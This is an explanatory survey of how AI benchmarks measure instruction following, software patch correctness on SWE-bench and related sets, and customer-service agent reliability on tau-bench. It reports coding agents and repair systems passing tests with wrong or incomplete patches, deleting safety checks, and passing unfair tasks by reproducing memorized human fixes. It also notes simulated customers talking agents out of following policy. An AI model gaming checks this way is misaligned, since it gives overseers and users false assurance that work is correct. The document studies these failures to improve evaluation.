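*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens as instructions accumulate. It gives each of 216 tasks between one and ten compatible instructions, and programs check whether the output follows each one. IFEval can't show this effect cleanly, because its prompts also differ in their underlying tasks.

The table compares GPT-4o's results with two predictions that assume its success on each instruction is independent of the others. The first raises its 94% success rate on single instructions to the power of the number of instructions. The second uses the same formula with the share of instructions it followed when given several together, which fell to 85% with ten instructions.

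| Instructions | Replies that followed all of them | Predicted from the single-instruction rate | Predicted from the rate when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 64% | 78% | 66% |
| 6 | 46% | 69% | 46% |
| 8 | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 21% | 54% | 20% |

The first prediction is far too optimistic, while the second is almost exact. Models follow each instruction less reliably when there are others, but the failures are close to independent. Harada and colleagues refined both predictions by using a separate success rate for each type of instruction. Across the models they compared, the average error at ten instructions was 34 points when the rates came from instructions given alone and 2 points when they came from instructions given together.

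Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better. OpenAI's o3-mini followed all ten instructions 78% of the time at its highest effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 did so 38% of the time, twice the rate of DeepSeek-V3, and in one example its reasoning goes through the instructions one by one.

The same replies show why a program is a better checker here than a language model. GPT-4o as a judge passed 65.7% of the replies to ten instructions, while the programs passed 21.3%. If the programs were right, at least two thirds of the replies that GPT-4o passed had broken an instruction.

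### Dozens of rules and exact lengths

Newer models can follow ten rules but still struggle with many more. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules tested.

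| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sonnet 5, predicted from its ten-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 77.4% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 59.9% |

The prediction assumes that models meet or break each rule independently, with the same average success rate per rule at every level. If anything, it should be too low, because the added rules about single words are easier than the five fixed ones. But the measured scores are much lower than predicted. Eliav reports the same collapse when counting only the five fixed rules, so the extra rules interfere even with requirements that the models could meet before. Part of the difficulty may come from the task itself, which involves fitting dozens of required words into an essay of limited length.

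Kutomanov avoids this problem by having a model replace words in meaningless text, so the content can't cause one rule to make another harder to satisfy. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could apply about 37 or 38 replacement rules at once and still get 95% of the replacements right.

Length is difficult even as a single requirement. Given only one instruction in Harada and colleagues' test, GPT-4o avoided commas every time but met a sentence-count requirement only 73% of the time. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark devoted to length, found models generally unreliable, especially when the requested text was long. One reason may be that models lose track of how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had three small open models estimate the length of their own text, and their errors grew as the text got longer. Among the Qwen models it tested, those that estimated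 length more accurately also tended to be better at producing the requested length.

### IFBench scores in 2026

The best models have improved a lot on IFBench since 2025. In May 2026, Ai2, the research institute that developed the benchmark, published scores measured by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis:

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
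| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 Haiku | 54.3% to 58.6% |

A later listing, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%. With 300 prompts, sampling error alone is about four points in either direction, so the order of the top few models means little. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap between Claude and the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench.

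Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks the rankings differ because most companies focus on training for coding and tool use, and that training rarely improves instruction following. If he is right, a high IFBench score partly reflects a company's decision to train for this sort of task. IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, so some scores may also be inflated because models were trained on them.

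### Obedience without taste

Hardly anyone needs a recipe in which no word appears twice. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem contrived, because they used only ones that a program can verify. Ai2 replies that people often ask for several things at once, and that missing even one can ruin an answer. This is a reason to combine requirements, but it doesn't justify choosing strange ones.

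A better defence of arbitrary constraints is that they test whether a model follows instructions without requiring a judgement of quality. If a user asks for a clear summary and gets a poor one, the model may have ignored the request or tried and written badly, or the judge may simply prefer another style. A ban on commas avoids this ambiguity. A model is also less likely to satisfy an unusual constraint just by writing as it normally does. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model will miss explicit requirements, including ordinary ones such as a word limit on a job application.

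A high score is much weaker evidence that the text is good. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a short enough reply with the wrong builder, city and year would pass. This kind of program can't check requirements about meaning, such as covering both sides of a dispute or leaving out anything a child wouldn't understand.

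Newer benchmarks check such requirements against written criteria. *LIFT* (2026) describes several, including AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts with an average of six to ten criteria each, written by experts. According to Kutomanov, a language model judges every criterion and a reply must meet them all. GPT-5 succeeded on 77.9%. These tests come closer to measuring what users want, but they again rely on a fallible judge. Harada and colleagues' result suggests caution, though their judge had to count letters and sentences, which language models do badly. A language model may judge questions of meaning more accurately.

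## Software patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A word limit is one of the few requirements that a short program can check completely. Programmers also check software with programs, called tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. But most software accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a test suite is an incomplete specification that covers only the cases someone thought to include.

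*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definitions used in program repair, the automatic fixing of bugs. A patch, or change to a program's code, is "plausible" if it passes all the available tests. A plausible patch is "correct" if it behaves in the same way as the fix the developer intended, and "overfitting" if it behaves differently.

A patch is "plausible" in this sense if it runs and gives the right answer on every test, even if it looks terrible to a programmer who reads it. This is a stricter standard than for a picture of a pear, which is plausible if it looks right at a glance.

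For example, suppose an online shop has a function that applies discount codes, which should work up to and including their expiry date:

```python
def total(price, percent_off, expires, today):
    if today >= expires:      # bug: should be today > expires
        return price
    return price * (100 - percent_off) / 100
```

The shop has two tests, both for a £100 order with a 20% code, and both expect a total of £80. One places the order five days before the code expires and passes. The other places it on the expiry date and fails because of the bug. The correct patch removes only the equals sign from the expiry check. Deleting the whole check also makes both tests pass, but it lets customers use expired codes for ever. A third test with an expired code would catch this, though nobody had a reason to write one while the function correctly rejected expired codes.

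### Kali, the system that only deletes code

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that this kind of deletion accounted for most of the apparent success of three repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, which date from before language models could write code. Each system tried many small changes to a faulty program and accepted those that passed the tests. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in programs such as PHP and Wireshark, although 36 of the 105 turned out to be deliberate changes to the software rather than bugs.

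Qi and colleagues reran the patches, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and then examined each patch that passed. They also built a fourth system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It could delete a statement, make a function return early, or force a condition to be always true or always false.

| | Patches examined | Patches that passed the tests | Correct patches | Bugs with a passing patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
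|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | | | | 27 | 3 |

RSRepair's developers had tried only 24 of the bugs, and the other systems had all 105.

Most of the reported patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed. The scripts that ran the tests had wrongly recorded passes. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. PHP's test script was written in PHP, and the repair system ran it on the patched version. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, the system would record a pass.

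Of the 181 patches that passed, 163 were equivalent to a single deletion. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that triggered the bug, so removing the feature or its safety check made the test pass. One such patch removed a check in libtiff and reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

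Kali did about as well as the more complicated systems. It found three correct patches, because deleting code is sometimes the right fix. Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for repairing software, but they thought its patches could help developers locate a bug.

They also checked whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch those, it produced no patches. Either no correct patch was among those GenProg could generate, or its search didn't find one.

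For each wrong patch they analysed, Qi and colleagues had a test that the patch fails. Anyone can run these tests, which makes the evidence unusually solid on a question where people might otherwise disagree.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Agents built on language models write much better patches than GenProg, and the best-known test of this skill is SWE-bench. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an "issue", a bug report or request that somebody posted on the website GitHub, and a human developer has already resolved it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the scoring:

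1. The agent receives the issue and the project's code as it was before the human fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed afterwards. These check that the agent has resolved the issue.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The agent gets credit only if every test passes, so this is a strict score.

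Many of these tests were unfair. In one task, a user reported that a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn had no effect. The developers decided to phase out the setting, and their test required a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion the agent was not shown.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and discarded any task that even one of them seriously objected to, which removed 68.3%. It chose 500 of the rest and published them as SWE-bench Verified. The developers rated each task on whether its tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a general comment box. The screening was therefore better suited to catching tests that reject correct patches than tests that accept wrong ones.

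### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed while fixing the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Excluding failures that only concerned coding conventions, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

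A project's own tests are incomplete too, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model write new ones. The model compared each of the agent's patches with the human fix and tried to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches.

Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they inspected a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had raised the agents' scores by a little over six points. The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Much of that range exists because the issues are often too vague to determine what the software should do.

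One of the wrong patches closely resembles the discount-code example. The mathematics library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. The human fix repaired the check. An agent called CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the reported error but also allowed imaginary coordinates in that case.

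Pure deletion was no longer the usual problem. In 21 of the 77 sampled patches, the difference came from something the agent had added or changed that the human had not, and in only 4 it came from a change the agent had left out. Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else.

Stricter checks have found errors in many patches that passed the original tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the existing tests never ran, as well as tests to catch patches generated to be wrong on purpose. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches by the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. An earlier manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), found that 12.5% of the passing patches by a GPT-4-based agent on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect and another 9.8% were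 incomplete.

Some of the 19.78% could be correct patches that were wrongly rejected, because a test written to match the human fix may require details that weren't in the issue. If the added tests were fair, these figures would all be minimums.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

A patch can behave correctly and still need work before anyone can use it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, investigated this in two studies.

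METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, four of which had passed. They asked whether each patch was ready to merge, which means adding it to the project's official code. None was, including the four that had passed:

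| Problem | Passing patches affected, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 |
| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so even an unfinished patch might have saved some time. None of the four passing patches could be merged as written, but a sample this small is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about 53%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the patches, and they didn't maintain the projects themselves.

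METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into their projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintained scikit-learn, one maintained the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintained the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

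The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. METR told them that humans had written some of the patches but didn't say which. This blinding was imperfect because maintainers could have recognised a fix already in their project or guessed from the style that an AI had written a patch. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub much as usual, but without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier study.

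The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their projects had merged all of them. METR divides by this figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

Test pass rates averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than merge rates, and 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and produced a patch the maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

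The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 fixes. At 95% confidence, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could be between about 55% and 81%, which would make the adjusted gap roughly 16 to 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at the low end.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

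- The patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do the main job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models.

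So the maintainers' standard includes requirements that no issue states. Someone who needs a quick fix for a private script may not care about them, but a project with hundreds of contributors has to. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting this standard. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The study doesn't cover models released after Sonnet 4.5.

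### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

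- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

In one task, a user requested that a tool for drawing diagrams of code take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human developer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function any other name fails. In another task, the human developer had fixed three bugs in SymPy at once. The agent receives the report of only one, but the tests cover all three.

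The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model found them difficult. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, which is well above the 5% to 10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't pick may include more flawed ones.

METR's maintainers had found far fewer false rejects. They reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The samples may explain part of the difference, since METR's was small and wasn't random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted correct patches that the tests had actually rejected. These counts can differ because an agent that fails an unfair task may also have written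 a bad patch.

If 82 tasks were impossible to pass fairly, a model that relied only on the issue and the code couldn't score above 83.6%. But a model trained on the human fix can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

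OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and each flagged task went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

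Some of these tasks instead have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, reproduced the human fix from its training data, or submitted an incomplete patch that weak tests failed to catch. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

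### What both errors do to a score

As with GenEval's checker, false accepts matter most for weak models and false rejects for strong ones. Suppose the tests for 20% of tasks reject every patch. On the other tasks, the tests pass every correct patch and also 20% of the wrong ones. If a model is equally good at both groups of tasks and writes correct patches for a share p of them, its measured score will be

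$$0.8 \times \bigl(p + 0.2(1-p)\bigr).$$

| Tasks with a correct patch | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% |
| 60% | 54.4% |
| 90% | 73.6% |

Near 44%, the score is right only because the two errors cancel out: it counts some wrong patches and misses some correct ones. The errors also shrink the differences between models, so a real improvement of 30 points, from 60% to 90%, shows up as about 19 points.

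This helps to reconcile the studies. Wang and colleagues examined agents that scored between 53% and 62% and found that those scores were too high. OpenAI examined models near the top of the scale, where unfair tests distort scores most.

A false reject is easy to mistake for a failure by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a set of tasks on reviving old software, reports 28 faults in the project's checking programs, including 24 that caused false rejects and 2 that caused false accepts. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. People usually investigate failures more closely than passes, so a count like this may well miss some false accepts.

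### Repairing the tests

Newer audits are designed to rely less on opinion. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train agents, and counts a suspected error only if running a real patch confirms it. If a test seems too strict, an agent writes a patch that follows the issue but differs from the human fix in the disputed detail, and the error counts only if the tests reject that patch. If a test seems too weak, the error counts only if there is a faulty patch that passes and an example that exposes the fault. Some opinion remains, because a language model still has to judge whether the alternative patch is a reasonable reading of the issue.

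*Veritas* (2026) applies the same rule to other benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work from the command line, it found that the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a deliberately corrupted output.

Adding the missing requirement to the issue can sometimes fix an unfair task. This is hard because the addition must not give away the solution, and the tests must still match the new text. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks.

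SWE-bench Pro now exists in several versions. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes 113 of the original 731 tasks because public audits had released specific evidence that they were faulty, and keeps 618. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) keeps 642 tasks after repairs. AI agents flagged problems, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours settling them. The engineers tested each repair by having the task solved again blind. A model's score on the original tasks isn't directly comparable with its score on either of these sets.

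## Customer-service agents run several times on the same request

A customer-service agent cancels bookings and refunds money while it is still talking to the customer, without the review a programmer can give a patch before merging it. A company needs the agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every day. Researchers therefore test these agents by running each task several times and reporting how often all the runs succeed.

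### A return in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench in 2024 at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The agent works for an imaginary online shop or airline and has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her script, if she can't do both, she should choose whichever saves more money and ask for both amounts. She is also scripted to be in debt, sad and very brief.

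A successful conversation goes roughly like this:

1. The agent finds her account from her name and postcode and looks up the order.
2. It checks the prices of other pet beds and chairs. The exchange would save her $41.64, and returning the bottle would save $54.04.
3. It explains the rule and tells her both amounts.
4. She chooses the return, and the agent enters it with the right order number, item number and credit card.

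A program then compares the final database with the only correct one, which contains this return and no other change. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent passes only if both checks succeed. It would fail if it exchanged the bed and chair, or if it told her she would get "about $54" back.

This kind of check needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each shop task, then searched the tasks with low success rates for scripts that a customer could interpret in two ways.

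### One success and eight in a row

GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed) was just under 25% for the shop. If every shop task had the same 61.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, pass^8 would be about 2% (0.612^8). The measured figure is about 12 times as high, so the failures must cluster in some of the tasks. For example, GPT-4o could have almost always solved a quarter of the tasks and had slightly worse than even odds on each of the others.

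The eight attempts use the same script and database, but the simulated customer's wording changes each time. A low pass^8 can therefore mean that the agent handles some wordings of a request but not others.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures at the shop. In just over half, the agent got a detail wrong, such as the product or the total price. In a quarter, it broke a rule or chose the wrong kind of action. In the rest, it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted the address corrected on all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

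They also removed the policy from the agent's instructions. This lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 4.4 points at the shop, where the rules are close to common sense, and by 22.4 points at the airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership level and cabin class.

### Later versions of the benchmark

GPT-4o's scores are now more than two years old, and the benchmark has grown. τ²-bench added a telecom company whose customers can take actions themselves, and τ³-bench added banking and voice calls.

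In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) ran three newer models three times on each τ²-bench task, using corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks. In English, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 75% of attempts, GPT-5-mini in 66% and Qwen3-235B in 45%, an average of 62%. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts, was about 0.66 times the success rate, or roughly 41%. The ratio would have been only about 0.4 if each model had the same chance of success on every task, so failures still cluster on particular tasks.

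Together, the models solved 92% of the airline tasks, 95.6% of the shop tasks and all of the telecom tasks at least once in nine attempts per task, yet more than a third of all attempts failed.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied how agents perform in five languages used in Southeast Asia. Success fell from 62% to 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and to 51% when they also translated the tools, policies and databases. In that last setting, Qwen solved the fewest tasks but had the highest ratio of pass^3 to success rate, 0.63. Kimi solved the most and had a ratio of 0.59. A weaker model can therefore be more consistent on the tasks it can do.

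Training on similar tasks can greatly raise the average success rate. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, generated 20,000 practice tasks and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them, partly with rewards based on the final state of the database. The model succeeded in 79.5% of attempts on τ²-bench, compared with 40.7% before this training. At that rate, pass^4 could be anywhere from 40% to 79.5%, depending on how often the failures fall on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on the office tasks described earlier were towards the top of the equivalent range.

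### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, measures much more than repeated success. The first version appeared in February 2026 and covered 14 models. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

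| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Reworded requests, faulty tools, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | GPT-4o reads the record of each run |

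They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and a second benchmark, GAIA, whose 165 questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds.

Their main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the February version, suggests that this lag could help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects while their benchmark scores have risen sharply.

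The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers combine their measurements. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the consistency score is the average of scores for outcomes, steps and costs. Consistency of outcomes across runs therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so an 18-point improvement in it would raise the total by two points. The scores for handling faulty tools and changed data formats, which also make up a ninth each, were already close to their maximum for most models.

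The comparison over time is also weakened by a difference in settings. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to reduce randomness, but reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran at their defaults. By the paper's classification, two of the eight models released before November 2025 were reasoning models, compared with four of the seven released since. Some of the newer models may therefore look less consistent than they would under equal conditions.

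Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

### What the consistency score rewards

Outcome consistency is closest to pass^k, but it treats success and failure alike. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are T tasks, the ICML version defines the score as

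$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

This replaced a flawed formula in an earlier preprint, and the researchers thank four readers for spotting the mistake. The appendix still describes the old method, which divides the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at the same accuracy. If a single task succeeds in a share p of its runs, its variance can only be p(1 − p), so the division gives the same answer for every task with mixed results. The score is then just the share of tasks on which all five runs agree.

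| Successes in five runs | Current formula | Older idea, applied to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

The new formula at least distinguishes an agent that fails one run in five from one that fails about half the time. In February, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Those scores predate the correction, so it isn't safe to compare them with later ones.

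Under both formulas, an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. With many runs, the current score equals

$$1 - 4 \times (\text{per-trial success rate} - \text{pass}^2).$$

Suppose one agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and has a pass^2 of 70%, while another succeeds in 20% and has a pass^2 of 10%. Both score 0.6, although the first is far more useful.

Scoring agents this way is defensible, because a company can give its staff the tasks that an agent always fails. But the score only measures how predictable the outcome is, so a buyer also needs to know the success rate.

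The consistency score is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although the researchers say their metrics are independent of it. If an agent's success rate is a, its score can't fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is zero at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 10% or 90%, and 0.81 at 95%. An agent that improves from failing nearly everything to solving half its tasks can therefore become less consistent, then regain consistency as it improves further. The paper reports a similar pattern on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

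Using five runs also inflates the score of an inconsistent agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but its five runs agree by chance often enough to give it an average score of 0.2.

The predictability score has a similar link to accuracy. It is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability score equals its success rate.

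For agents that already succeed more than half the time, reliability should rise with accuracy under both formulas. The formulas are therefore unlikely to explain the slow progress the researchers found among the better models. They are a more plausible explanation for weak models, which started with high reliability scores because they failed consistently.

### Rewording the request

Surprisingly, most models coped well with faulty tools but were more sensitive to changes in a request's wording. To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They then divided the success rate on the rewritten requests by the rate on the originals.

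Most of the leading models lost little performance on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, however the request is worded. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search, and the misunderstanding grows with each step.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the rewriting. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewritten version names both France and Paris, which does the first two steps for the agent. This makes the question easier, but a rewrite could also drop a detail the agent needs. The only filtering the paper describes removes stray formatting and very short texts, so nobody seems to have checked that each version still had the same answer.

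The test with faulty tools may have been too gentle. The researchers injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, however, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, so the share of calls that return one is

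$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

If the experiments followed this code, an agent that made ten calls per task would see an error on only about one task in five. One would expect scores close to the maximum on a test this mild. The researchers say their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in real use.

### Confidence and safety

A company could let an agent handle the cases it rates with high confidence and pass the others to staff. This requires the agent to give higher confidence ratings to the cases it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every case and succeeds on 70% of them is well calibrated, but the company can't use its ratings to decide which cases staff should take.

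Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but telling successes from failures has proved harder. On the airline tasks, every agent was overconfident, and most models' confidence ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but they were generally no better at identifying which tasks they would fail, and some were worse.

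The safety evaluation used GPT-4o to check the airline conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks and customers talking the agent out of following policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

The safety score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a disaster on the other 1% would score 0.99. The researchers kept safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with other results would hide such rare disasters. They recommend treating it as a separate requirement. The verdicts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation.

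### Errors in the airline tasks

The Princeton study used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because in 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24. GPT-4o's 35.2% success rate covers all 50 tasks. If it passed none of the 24 flawed tasks, its success rate on the other 26 was about 68%.

Every model was substantially more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and almost all scored better on predictability and safety. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so with confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

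Consistency didn't reliably improve. This makes sense because a good agent will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, and the consistency formula gives a perfect score for failing every time. Flawed tasks also make failures cluster, so some of the clustering in older τ-bench results may have come from the benchmark.

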